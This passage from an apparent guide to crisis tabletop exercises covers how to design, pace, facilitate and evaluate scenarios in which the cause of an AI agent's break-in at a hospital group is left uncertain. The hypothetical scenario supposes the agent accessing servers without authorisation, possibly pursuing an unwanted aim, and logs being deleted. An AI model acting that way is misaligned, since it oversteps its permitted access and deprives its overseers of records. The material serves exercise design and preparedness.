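The designers need to work out in advance what the proposed check would show. Suppose investigators would find the hospital on the list 80% of the time if a wrong setting was responsible, and 5% of the time under either other explanation. The check would then be useful, because finding the hospital would raise the probability of a wrong setting from 14% to 72%, and not finding it would lower the probability to 3%. Asking whether the agent acted at machine speed would not help, because it would have done so under all three explanations.

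Players should also consider what would happen if they acted on the leading explanation and the cell was right. They may find that isolating the agent makes sense whichever explanation is true, but that publicly calling it a rogue AI makes sense under only one of them. The cell can therefore help even when its explanation is false.

### When the cell goes wrong

Players may listen politely to the cell and carry on as before. They are likely to do this if the cell gets only two minutes at the end of a turn and nobody has to reply. The main remedies are requiring the chair to answer and giving the cell enough time to prepare a serious case. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes a firm that has someone spend days writing the case against the firm's own decision and then answer questions about it. An exercise cannot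 usually spare days, but the cell can draft its page while the players discuss the first injects.

A persuasive speaker can cause the opposite problem by convincing players of a weak explanation. Organisers can reduce this risk by matching the speakers' seniority, as Team A's managers failed to do, and by making the cell admit the weakest part of its case. If the two sets of private probabilities show that the average for a wrong setting jumped from 14% to 50% after the cell spoke, the facilitator should ask which piece of evidence players now read differently. Players may have noticed something they had overlooked, but if nobody can name it, they were probably responding to the speaker's delivery. A neutral official can then explain how most specialists would read the evidence, which also guards against false balance.

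Players may also infer the answer from the cell's presence. Suppose an organiser includes a red cell in 80% of exercises where the leading explanation is wrong, but only 20% of those where it is right. A regular player who thinks the leading explanation is 60% likely should lower that to 27% on seeing the cell. The organiser can prevent this by including a cell in every exercise of a series, whatever the truth, and telling players so at the start. If several alternatives to the leading explanation are open, the organiser can assign one to the cell at random, so that players learn nothing from the choice either.

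### Language models as the red cell

A language model could write the cell's case in seconds, without an official's possible reluctance to contradict a minister. The nearest test is a war game that the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, held in April 2025. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes how six players worked with AI assistants that had fixed personalities, such as a "Pacifist" that preferred the least aggressive option and an "Aggressor" that preferred the most aggressive. Three-quarters of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. This is encouraging, but the sample was tiny, the players chose their own assistants, and none of the assistants was assigned to argue for another explanation.

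Some answers in the game were so long that they overwhelmed or discouraged players. In earlier testing, a small model, Mistral 7B, often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when this did not suit its assigned personality. A weak model arguing for another explanation might also drift back towards the leading one halfway through its case. Larger models kept to their roles better, and the current ones are far more capable than GPT-4o, which the players used.

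Brennan and colleagues consider a model's tendency to invent plausible details an advantage in an open-ended war game. In a red cell it would be a serious fault, because an invented log entry could rule out an explanation that the designers meant to keep open. An organiser who uses a model should give it only the released injects, require it to cite the inject behind each factual claim, and have the control team check the page before players see it. A person who finds the case convincing could then present it and answer questions. If Nemeth is right that role-play weakens dissent, players may dismiss an argument even more readily when they know the software that wrote it would produce the opposite argument on request.

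## What does ambiguity cost, and how do facilitators keep play moving?

The main drawback of ambiguity is the time it takes. A red cell takes 15 to 20 minutes of an hour-long turn, and players also have to read the evidence, argue about it and ask for more. If each of 12 players spends two minutes saying who they suspect, the group has used a fifth of a two-hour exercise before discussing any response. Facilitators can limit the delay in several ways, but all of them have side effects, and a careless facilitator can give away the answer.

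### Where the time goes

Officials can spend a long time on diagnosis even when the cause isn't hidden. In the exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, 15 to 20 senior officials per session played cabinet members. In their scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, players faced an equally capable rival model that had few safeguards and was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. The scenario described the misuse, but players still spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

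Shamir and colleagues link this to a lack of agreed thresholds for when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis. The officials were unsure how serious the situation was, rather than who caused it, so these sessions cannot show how a hidden cause affects play. They do suggest that organisers should not blame every slow start on ambiguity. They also suggest that, if the exercise is about diagnosing the cause, the briefing can save time by stating that the government has already declared an emergency, so players don't have to argue about whether to declare one.

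The cause was harder to work out in RAND's Societal Warfare games. Arnold, Doll and colleagues (2026) report on seven two-hour runs in which China exploited Americans' grievances about AI safety and lost jobs, first through an influence campaign and then through physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart, and players struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time to be useful. The games had no comparison group that knew from the start who was responsible, and some of the delay may have come from the difficulty of choosing a response, since conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber measures looked inadequate.

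Whether such a delay is a problem depends on the organiser's goal. RAND wanted to identify capabilities the government lacks, and the slow attribution led it to recommend faster ways to trace these campaigns and share information about them. A company using the same two hours to rehearse a shutdown procedure might never have reached it.

Players can also keep asking for more information indefinitely. Their requests are often sensible, especially when they are in the position of the officials Shamir and colleagues describe, who depended on what the developer chose to tell them about its model. But asking is also a comfortable way to avoid a decision, because it is hard to criticise a minister for wanting the facts, and in an exercise no real patient suffers during the delay.

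Missing facts also give players more room to dispute the scenario. A security expert may insist that an agent could not have got past a safeguard, and the control team cannot explain how it did without revealing the cause. Other players fill the gaps themselves. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) recall in *Wargames as Data* that players of SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation, treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the board had no such labels. In an AI exercise, players may fill the gaps with the last incident they read about.

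Players who get neither answers nor progress will become frustrated. Riecker (2020), in *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected*, advises controllers to watch for players straying, because a gentle nudge is usually enough if it comes early. Frustration can also spoil the results, since players who lose interest may make decisions without thinking about the consequences.

Ambiguity also gives the control team more work. If the team prepares answers to 20 likely questions for three possible explanations, it has 60 combinations to check, although many answers will be the same under all three. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, estimates that a tabletop exercise takes four to eight weeks to plan. Confusingly, it also gives six months as the minimum for discussion-based exercises. Neither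 figure includes time for preparing evidence that fits several causes.

### Realism, analysis and engagement

Reddie and colleagues describe a "wargamer's trilemma" between analytical utility (how well researchers can draw conclusions from the game), realism and engaging play. Designers who improve one often have to give up some of another. For example, having a player who commands a country choose rations, uniforms and camp layouts for thousands of troops could make a game more realistic, but few people would want to play it.

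Their examples show the trade-off. In the International Crisis War Game, expert players act as a national security cabinet for three hours. The countries are fictional and the adversary follows a script, so researchers can change one feature and compare how teams respond. However, nothing a team does in round one affects round two, which may make players care less about their choices. In Island Intercept, live opponents play the United States and China in a conflict over Taiwan. They use cards for cyber capabilities and dice to decide what works. This game is more engaging, but players may act out their own stereotypes of Washington and Beijing, which makes the results harder to interpret.

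Structured ambiguity mainly adds realism. It probably reduces engagement somewhat, since players have more to read before they can act, although a good mystery can also draw people in. The effect on analysis depends on how the evidence is released. If groups can uncover it in any order, the organiser needs more groups to draw general conclusions. Reddie and colleagues call their model a simplification, and designers can't use it to calculate how much realism would justify an hour of playing time.

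It does help designers decide how much of the method to show players. Policymakers may be put off by complicated rules that hobby gamers might enjoy, so ministers don't need to see the evidence matrix during play or learn Bayes' rule. They need short injects and a clear question, both of which the designers should test on colleagues beforehand.

The Intelligence Rising team has had to balance the same aims in its 43 games about competition between AI developers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues limit players to two policy actions per turn, which forces them to prioritize. Facilitators decide on the spot what those actions achieve, and their approaches vary. The team also acknowledges that facilitators steer the story. That does limited harm in a game meant to explore possible futures, but in an exercise about diagnosis it could lead players to the answer.

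### Getting a decision before the cause is known

Most methods for keeping play moving come from people who run exercises, not from experiments comparing them. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Tabletop Exercise Program Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020), for instance, makes the facilitator responsible for covering the objectives within the time available and suggests preparing extra questions.

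A decision deadline stops players from spending the whole session discussing the evidence, and it works better if it comes from the story. In the scenario where an AI agent has broken into a hospital group's servers, the facilitator could say that the ambulance service needs to know by noon whether the hospitals can take emergency patients tonight. Doing nothing then has consequences. Hurley reports that CYGNVS, a company that sells incident-response software, recommends time constraints as a realistic obstacle. But groups under time pressure tend to dwell on what everybody already knows, so the facilitator should ask players for their private evidence well before the deadline.

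If players cannot agree on the cause, the facilitator can ask what they would do under each explanation. The question might be, "Suppose an attacker was steering the agent. What would you do this afternoon?" The facilitator then repeats it for the other two explanations and writes the answers on a board:

| Possible action | Outside attacker | Unwanted aim | Wrong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the agent and copy its records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
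| Change the passwords that someone published online | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withdraw the model from all customers | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Ask the police to find an attacker | Yes | No | No |
| Check other customers' settings | No | No | Yes |

The top two rows are no-regret actions, which the group can order immediately. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise looked for such actions themselves, but a group that has been arguing for half an hour may need a prompt. However, working through three cases takes longer than working through one, and giving them equal time can make them seem equally likely. Players may also settle for the no-regret actions and never decide on the others, so the facilitator should then ask which of the remaining actions cannot wait.

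When the right action depends on the cause, players can work out how sure of the cause they need to be before acting. Suppose withdrawing the model from all customers would cost £10 million, and would prevent £20 million of damage if the agent was pursuing an unwanted aim and none otherwise. Withdrawal is worthwhile on average if the chance of an unwanted aim is above 10/20, or 50%. By the designers' figures, that chance is 33% after the first two injects, 40% after the third and 57% after the fourth, so the last inject should change the decision. Two players who put the chance at 60% and 80% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should favour withdrawal.

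Designers can use the same calculation to check that the diagnosis matters. If withdrawal would prevent £40 million of damage, the threshold falls to 25%, and players should withdraw the model regardless of the four injects. At least one important decision should have a threshold that the evidence can cross. Ministers will rarely have such precise figures, and they also have to consider lives and public trust, but a rough threshold is still useful.

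A quick vote shows the facilitator whether players really disagree. Each player writes down a percentage for each explanation, totalling 100%, and the facilitator reads out the highest and lowest figure for each. This takes about two minutes and keeps the facilitator from mistaking one confident speaker's view for the group's. Averages alone are misleading, because a group split between 10% and 90% can have the same average as a group that agrees on 50%. Players may feel they have to defend a number once they have written it down, though anonymous cards reduce this pressure. Frequent votes can also give too much weight to the latest inject, and two votes are probably enough for a short exercise.

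### Rationing and answering questions

A limit on information requests keeps players from waiting for certainty. The group might get two requests per turn, with the chair deciding which to send. Players then have to ask which facts would change their decision, a useful habit in a real crisis. The limit can feel artificial because real ministers have no quota of questions. The facilitator should therefore give a reason for it within the story, such as investigators having time to follow only two leads before noon. Questions about the rules or the wording of an inject shouldn't count toward the limit, so that players can still clear up confusion.

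Prepared answers save the control team from improvising. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, recommend writing reply templates for the questions and responses that designers expect and also for less obvious ones, along with notes to help inexperienced instructors. In an exercise with an uncertain cause, the control team needs a few standard replies:

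- **A fact:** "The agent had access to the hospital's servers for six hours."
- **Not known yet:** "Investigators are still searching. They expect a result by 17:00 tomorrow."
- **Not recoverable:** "The company never kept those records."
- **Not relevant:** "The designers did not specify this, and it has no bearing on the cause."

When the control team replies "Not known yet," it should say when players can expect an answer, because otherwise the reply sounds like a refusal and players will ask again. If the team gives this reply only to important questions, players will quickly learn which questions are important, so some minor facts should be unavailable as well. The designers should also check that the reply would be about equally likely under each explanation of the crisis.

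If a player says the scenario is impossible, the facilitator can put the objection in a "parking lot". The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program's *Facilitator Guide* (2020) suggests keeping this list for valid points that would take the conversation off topic, so that the right people can discuss them later. This keeps one expert from taking up ten minutes with a technical detail. But if the expert is right and the mistake affects the diagnosis, the control team should correct it at once.

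### Getting past a stall

A time jump, like the week between RAND's two turns, lets players see evidence that investigators would need days to collect. *Research Brief · Facilitator Preparation*, an anonymous guide, suggests stages at the start of the incident, after one hour, after 24 hours, and after 72 hours or a week. But players lose control of the time in between. They may object that they would never have waited a week, or learn that they can get the answer by waiting. The facilitator can address both problems by describing what the group's decisions achieved during the gap and what its delays made worse.

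The anonymous guide also describes a "contingency inject", which the control team holds back and uses only if players drift or stall. A reserve inject like this should add pressure without adding evidence about the cause, for example:

> EXERCISE ONLY. The hospital group's chief executive will speak to reporters in 15 minutes and wants to know what the government will say about the cause.

This inject would have the same value in every column of the evidence matrix, because the chief executive would face reporters whatever had happened. Only slow groups receive it, which makes groups slightly harder to compare, so the notetaker should record when the control team used it.

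Exercises can also stall because players miss a step. Vykopal and colleagues drew lessons from 25 exercises they ran for 743 people, mostly undergraduates, between October 2024 and March 2026. Designers who set the software to send an inject when a team reached a milestone, such as using a certain tool, sometimes assumed the action was obvious. When teams didn't take it, the next inject didn't arrive. Vykopal and colleagues advise designers to ask, for every trigger, what happens if teams never take the expected action.

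A time limit on each essential inject keeps play from stalling, but slower groups then get the clue without working it out and may not realise that they missed a step. Notes showing whether each clue arrived through play or because time ran out help reveal these missed steps.

Triggers that need a person's approval can cause another delay. When several teams reached such a milestone at the same time, some had to wait for an instructor while others moved on. One remedy was to let teams continue and mark their answers afterwards, but then they got no immediate feedback. Vykopal and colleagues base these lessons on questionnaires and discussions among eight instructors, so they are useful warnings about design but don't measure how ministers would behave. A display of completed milestones cannot show whether a silent group is stuck or thinking, and Vykopal and colleagues also warn that a facilitator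 who follows the software too closely can miss what is happening in the room.

### A two-hour plan

The plan below combines these methods with the format Smith and colleagues describe, which has two turns, an expert briefing and a look back at the first decisions. It uses the hospital scenario. The three explanations are an outside attacker, an unwanted aim and a wrong setting. There are 12 players, one of whom chairs, plus a facilitator, an expert briefer, a control team of two and a notetaker.

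| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The facilitator explains the roles, the two decisions, and the limit of two information requests per turn. Players hear that all messages are safe to open but that fictional senders may be wrong or lying. |
| 7–15 | The expert describes the break-in, which players learn about at 10:00 on day one. Inject 1 reports that the agent acted at machine speed. Players ask clarifying questions. |
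| 15–17 | Players vote privately on the three explanations. |
| 17–27 | The group chooses actions that make sense whatever the cause. |
| 27–29 | Inject 2 reports that the agent used login credentials that someone had published online. |
| 29–37 | Players discuss the evidence and send up to two information requests. The control team replies in writing at minute 36. |
| 37–49 | The facilitator asks what the group would do under each explanation. |
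| 49–54 | The chair announces the first decision before the noon deadline, including what the government will say publicly. |
| 54–58 | The story jumps to 18:00 on day two. The facilitator describes the results of the group's decisions, and inject 3 reveals that the agent's recorded reasoning mentions a test. |
| 58–66 | Players discuss the new evidence and send up to two more requests. The control team replies at minute 65. |
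| 66–68 | Inject 4 reports that the logs have been deleted. |
| 68–70 | Players vote again. |
| 70–76 | Players with very different estimates explain which evidence they read differently. |
| 76–90 | The group reconsiders its first decision and discusses whether to withdraw the model. The control team sends the reserve inject at minute 82 if nobody has proposed a course of action. |
| 90–95 | The chair announces the second decision. |
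| 95–120 | Debriefing. |

Players spend about 30 minutes on the main diagnostic activities (reading injects 2 and 4, discussing evidence, voting and comparing estimates) and 46 minutes choosing and announcing responses. If the group is still debating the cause at minute 45, it is behind, and the facilitator should move it on to the decision even if the argument is interesting.

The first vote takes place before the evidence favours any explanation, so a group that already assigns an 80% probability to an outside attacker brought that view into the exercise. The facilitator shouldn't mention this at the time, but the notetaker should keep the cards for the debriefing.

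In this plan, information requests can give players a clearer picture while leaving all three explanations possible. Suppose the designers have drawn the unwanted aim as the ground truth, and players use a request in turn one to order a search for outside commands. The control team replies that investigators will finish on day two, and after the time jump players learn that the search found nothing. Based on the designers' figures, this group's probabilities after all four injects would be about 11% for an attacker, 71% for an unwanted aim and 18% for a wrong setting, compared with 29%, 57% and 14% for a group that never asked.

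The exercise has no time for a red cell or a pair of disagreeing experts. An organiser could add one by extending the exercise to two and a half hours, which is still near the short end of the two to eight hours that Zacharis and colleagues give as typical for a tabletop exercise. If time runs short, it is better to cut the discussion of inject 3 than the debriefing. Trainees in Vykopal and colleagues' exercises consistently wanted more time to compare decisions and hear the reasoning behind the scenario.

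### How a facilitator can leak the answer

A facilitator who knows the true cause may reveal it without meaning to. They might say "interesting" when one player mentions the agent's aims but only nod when another mentions an attacker. Reading an inject slowly, or returning to it twice, signals to players that it matters. Answering some questions in detail and deferring others can be just as revealing.

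Suppose a facilitator says "tell me more" after 60% of the remarks that support the true explanation and 30% of those that support a false one. To a player who notices the pattern, each "tell me more" favors the explanation under discussion by 2 to 1. Three of them, if independent, favor it by 8 to 1, which is stronger evidence than any single inject in the hospital scenario provides, since the most diagnostic one separates any two explanations by only 6 to 1.

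These signals can be very small. The horse Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but in 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that it was responding to slight, unintended movements by the people asking the questions. Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Many police forces guard against such signals in identity parades by putting an officer in charge who doesn't know which person is the suspect. Neither case proves that facilitators leak answers to officials, but a similar precaution would take little effort.

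A script is the easiest way to keep the facilitator from steering players. The facilitator reads each inject once, as written, and lists the explanations in a random order. Whenever a player suggests a cause, the facilitator asks, "What else would you expect to see if that were true?" The control team answers all information requests in writing and at set times, so that a fast reply does not reveal which questions the designers expected. The drawback is that a facilitator who sticks to the script may have to pass over a remark that deserves a better question.

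A facilitator who doesn't know the true cause is less likely to give it away and can speak more freely. This is practical in the hospital scenario because the same four injects fit all three causes. The organiser would only have to leave out the page of the facilitator's handbook that names the cause. The expert who gives the briefing should not know the cause either. The main drawback is that the facilitator can't safely improvise facts and has to refer questions about them to the control team, which slows play a little.

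People who know the answers should stay out of the players' conversation. CISA tells evaluators not to prompt players or answer their questions. The same rule makes sense for the control team, who should preferably sit where players cannot see their faces.

An outsider may make a good facilitator. The State of Oregon considers the ability to keep a discussion on track more important than specific subject knowledge, and warns that direct involvement in an organisation's operations can make it harder for a facilitator to be objective. CISA lists relevant expertise among the qualities of a good facilitator. But if an expert briefs the players and a control team answers their questions, the facilitator needs only enough technical knowledge to follow the argument.

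### How much ambiguity suits which players

Senior officials and executives can usually handle an uncertain cause, but they should not have to do the forensics. NRD Cyber Security's *Designing an engaging and realistic TTX for an organisation* says that the company always tries to include ambiguity, incomplete information and outside pressure in injects for management, so that managers practise asking the right questions and making decisions. This describes a vendor's own practice and isn't evidence that it works, but it fits what senior people do in a crisis. Three possible explanations and four short injects are probably enough for a two-hour exercise. The uncertainty should affect a decision the players have to make, such as whether to accuse someone or withdraw a product.

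Technical teams need raw material to investigate. NRD Cyber Security gives them logs, alerts and notifications from outside companies, and builds the injects around a sequence of known attack methods. These players can handle more injects and more explanations, but they will expect to resolve some of the uncertainty by investigating. If a log would exist in real life, they will ask for it, and they will lose patience with "not known yet" by the third time they hear it. The evidence must also be technically consistent, because an expert who finds an impossible timestamp may reasonably treat it as a clue.

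Hurley's article divides the objectives in a similar way. Technical staff might practise their documented procedures and note where they had to improvise, while executives decide whether to pay a ransom and weigh the financial, legal and reputational risks. If both groups share a room, the specialists may debate log entries while everyone else waits. Two linked sessions may work better. The technical team studies the evidence in the morning and writes a one-page assessment, which the senior group has to act on in the afternoon. The control team should have its own version of the assessment ready, in case the morning group runs out of time or accidentally rules out an explanation.

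Beginners need the least ambiguity. After a first exercise with a known cause, the next could have two explanations that are equally likely at the start, and one inject with clear evidence for one of them. If that evidence favoured the explanation by 4 to 1, its probability would rise from 50% to 80%, so players would have a good reason to change their minds but could still be wrong. Teams should also be small. Vykopal and colleagues found that teams of three worked best in their student exercises, because pairs sometimes lacked different perspectives and some members of larger teams contributed less.

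Beginners also benefit from having a facilitator. The software that Vykopal and colleagues used can run an exercise without one, which makes it possible to train hundreds of people, but then nobody draws out disagreements or slows down a group that agrees too quickly. Organisers could reasonably use the automated version to teach procedures and keep scenarios with an uncertain cause for sessions with a facilitator.

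## How can organisers tell whether the ambiguity worked?

The ambiguity worked if players were unsure of the cause when the designers meant them to be, and if their views and decisions then followed the evidence. To judge this, organisers need test readers before the exercise and players during it to write down how likely they think each possible cause is. A lively discussion isn't enough, because a group can argue at length about a cause that everyone privately guessed from the first inject.

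### Testing the injects on readers

Designers should first give the injects to about eight people who have not worked on the scenario and don't know the answer. The readers see one inject at a time. After each, they give every explanation a probability and write a one-sentence reason for that probability.

The designers then compare these figures with their evidence matrix. In the hospital scenario, the matrix puts the chance of an outside attacker at 50% after inject 2. If most readers write between 40% and 60%, they are unsure, as planned. If half write 90% and half write 10%, every reader is nearly certain and the inject probably needs rewriting.

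The sentences of explanation help organisers find the fault. Suppose an inject reads, "The agent acted without authorisation." One reader may take this to mean nobody at the company had approved the break-in, which fits all three explanations. Another may think the agent knowingly broke a rule, which points to an unwanted aim.

The averages don't have to match the matrix exactly, because the matrix's numbers are mostly educated guesses and eight readers give only a rough average. If their answers typically lie about 20 points from the average, the average itself could be 14 points off by chance. A move in the wrong direction is more worrying, as is a jump to 95% for one explanation. After rewriting an inject, the designers need to test it on new readers, because the old ones have already seen the evidence.

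Colleagues from the same office may share the designers' blind spots. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for such blind spots in surveys and experiments by having a language model play 50 people of different backgrounds and comparing how they interpret a question. The answers don't need to resemble real people's, because a question that readers can understand in several incompatible ways is faulty whoever finds the problem. In the developers' own comparison, the tool produced more new and useful criticisms than human pilot studies did. Nobody has tested it on crisis injects, but it would be an easy way to catch bad wording before human readers estimate the probabilities.

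### Recording what players believe and decide

After every inject, each player writes on a card how likely they think each explanation is, as a percentage, and which response they would choose if the decision were theirs alone. The facilitator reads out the votes that help to pace the discussion, but not these cards. If organisers worry that asking so often exaggerates the effect of the latest inject, they can pick half the players at random and ask them only at the end.

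The notetaker records each group decision and when it was made. The control team records which questions players asked and what answers they got, because groups that got different answers should reach different probabilities.

A fair comparison also accounts for what each player believed at the start. The table shows a hypothetical player who suspected an attacker before seeing any diagnostic evidence. The middle column shows the result of applying the designers' matrix to that player's starting view. Each cell gives the percentages for an attacker, an unwanted aim and a wrong setting.

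| After inject | Where the evidence should lead this player | What the player wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machine speed | 60 / 20 / 20 | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| 2. Published credentials | 75 / 17 / 8 | 70 / 20 / 10 |
| 3. Reasoning mentions a test | 43 / 29 / 29 | 65 / 20 / 15 |
| 4. Deleted logs | 55 / 36 / 9 | 70 / 20 / 10 |

The player responded sensibly to the credentials but hardly reacted when the agent's reasoning mentioned a test. One player who does this may be stubborn, but if 10 of 12 do it, the inject was probably unclear, or the designers overestimated how much it should matter.

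Organisers can also use the cards to check whether decisions followed beliefs. In the earlier cost example, withdrawing the agent's model from customers made sense if the chance of an unwanted aim was above 50%. This player put it at 20%, so a vote to withdraw would look inconsistent. The player may have a good reason, such as fear for patients' lives, so the facilitator should ask before calling the vote a mistake. If players with estimates above and below 50% all want to withdraw the model, the uncertainty made no difference to that decision, and the designers should build the next exercise around a different decision.

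### Scoring a player's probabilities

The Brier score, which Friedman and colleagues used for yes-or-no forecasts, also works when there are several explanations. For each explanation, the organiser takes the difference between the player's probability and the truth (1 if the explanation is true, 0 if it is false) and squares it. The score is the sum of these squares, from 0 for a perfect answer to 2 for the worst possible. These scores aren't comparable with the yes-or-no ones, which square only one difference.

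Suppose the true cause is an unwanted aim. A player whose final estimates were 20% for an attacker, 70% for an unwanted aim and 10% for a wrong setting has gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and scores 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.14. A player who ended with 60%, 30% and 10% in the same order scores 0.86. A player who gave each explanation one third would score 0.67.

If the designers had drawn the attacker as the true cause, the same two players would have scored 1.14 and 0.26 for the same reasoning. To reduce the role of luck, the organiser can score each player under all three causes and average the scores, weighted by the designers' final probabilities of 29%, 57% and 14%. The first player then gets 0.60 and the second 0.75, and the best possible average is 0.57. This rewards players for reading the evidence well, provided the matrix is sound.

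Neither method can show that a player is well calibrated, meaning that the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Each exercise has only one true cause, so four cards from the same exercise still give only one result. Even ten exercises would be too few, because a player whose 70% judgments came true only half the time would still have about a one-in-six chance of getting at least seven out of ten right.

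### A fair test of withholding the cause

The cards can show that players were uncertain, but not that withholding the cause changed what they did. To test that, organisers need to tell some groups the cause and compare their decisions with those of the groups that weren't told. A proposal in War on the Rocks calls for "experimental wargames", which run control and treatment games at the same time, and an article in Lawfare also argues for comparing control and treatment games.

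In the hospital scenario, every group would get the same injects, timetable and facilitator's script, and only one sentence in the opening briefing would differ. Half the groups would read that a wrong setting caused the break-in, and the other half that investigators don't yet know the cause. The true cause would be the same for both. The organiser would first form the groups, spreading experienced officials evenly among them, and then assign the briefings at random. Running the groups at the same time keeps one from telling another the answer. Whoever classifies the decisions afterwards should not know which briefing each group had.

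The organiser also has to choose the main outcome in advance, so that a chance difference in some other outcome isn't mistaken for an effect of the ambiguity. A sensible choice would be whether the group orders at least two no-regret actions, meaning actions worth taking whatever the cause. Players who know the cause have less reason to look for such actions, so perhaps 30% of those groups would order at least two, compared with 60% of the groups that don't know.

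*Statistical primer* gives a standard formula for the number of groups needed in each arm of such a comparison. It uses the two percentages, their average (45%) and two constants. The first, 1.960, corresponds to the 5% significance level, a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. The second, 0.842, corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

1. 1.960 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) = 1.379
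2. 0.842 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.565
3. (1.379 + 0.565)² ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² = 3.78 ÷ 0.09 = 42

The test therefore needs 42 groups in each arm, or 84 in all, which is about 1,000 people with 12 players in each group. Counting players instead of groups would not help, because people who have discussed a decision together don't give independent answers. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 30% to 45%, would take 163 groups in each arm.

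Published exercises usually report only a few runs; RAND's Robot Insurgency reports four. Suppose an organiser gives one briefing to two groups and a different briefing to two others, and exactly two of the four groups would choose a particular option whatever their briefing said. Random assignment would give those two groups the same briefing one time in three, so a result in which every group with one briefing chose the option and no group with the other did would be very weak evidence that the briefing mattered. Smith and colleagues do not claim more than so few runs can support, and they plan to look for trends once RAND has run a scenario often enough. RAND's programme completed 52 runs in roughly its first year, so 84 runs of a single scenario would be a large but not unrealistic task.

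An organiser who only needs to know about first reactions can run fewer sessions. They can randomly assign different briefings to players in the same room and ask them to write down their preferred response before anyone speaks. The answers are still fairly independent at that point, so seven sessions of 12 players would supply the 84 answers. This would not show what happens once players start persuading each other.

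### Language models as players

Language models could play the same exercise hundreds of times for very little money. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely such models resemble experts. In the study, 214 people with national security experience, divided into 48 teams, played a game about a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Three OpenAI models then simulated whole teams in the same game.

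Players could choose among 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the humans did, but GPT-4 matched the humans on only ten and GPT-4o on nine, though both are more capable models. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the instructions emphasised that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. These are serious faults when a simulation stands in for an exercise about uncertainty, because the organiser wants to see who disagrees and why.

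The models did better on whether changing the scenario changes the decisions, which is what an experiment tests. The researchers varied the accuracy of an AI weapon, the training of its crew, and whether China wanted to escalate. Only China's stance affected the human teams' decisions. The same was true for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the crew's training also affected GPT-3.5's decisions.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of graduate students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time in round one, falling to 16–33% in round two. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students about 17–33% of the time. The comparison is a little harsh on the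 models, because a second group of students might also have disagreed with the first.

A simulated experiment can also produce effects that don't appear in people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the original main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models can recover the direction of an effect but not reliably its size. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), simulated averages can resemble human averages even when the variation between simulated respondents does not resemble the variation between people.

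Simulated groups are therefore useful for rehearsal, such as finding a confusing inject or seeing which decisions seem most sensitive to the briefing. They should not count towards the 84. Hullman and colleagues describe statistical methods that can make the estimates more precise by combining model predictions with human results, but these methods still need a sample of real groups.

### Collecting reasons before revealing the cause

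Players should learn the true cause in the debriefing unless the organiser has a good reason to keep it secret, such as other groups that have yet to play. In that case, the organiser can send everyone the answer when the series ends. Players should write down their final probabilities and their reasons before they learn the answer.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it, makes later recollections unreliable. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read short passages about events such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students were not told how the event ended. The rest were each told one of four possible endings, so most of them heard a false one. Students who heard no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put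 it at 57%. In all 24 comparisons, hearing an outcome made it seem more likely, by an average of 11 percentage points.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after defeats. Players who have just heard that an attacker was responsible may likewise insist that the published credentials were the obvious clue. Asking them to ignore the answer probably won't help, because Fischhoff found that people overestimated what they would have known without it.

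Replications of the hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful one with 890 participants and two that failed. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, also reproduced the effect. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that participants who had learned an outcome rated it as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before, the reverse of the usual bias, but their memories of what they had expected still shifted towards it. In a debriefing, players can easily avoid this memory problem by looking up what they wrote on their cards during the exercise.

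A 25-minute debriefing could start with three minutes for the final cards and seven for players to explain their decisions. The control team would then reveal the cause and the evidence matrix, and players would spend the remaining time comparing the matrix with their cards. RAND's players look back on their first decisions only after learning the cause, so a card at the end of turn one would record their reasons at the time.

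### Misleading players fairly

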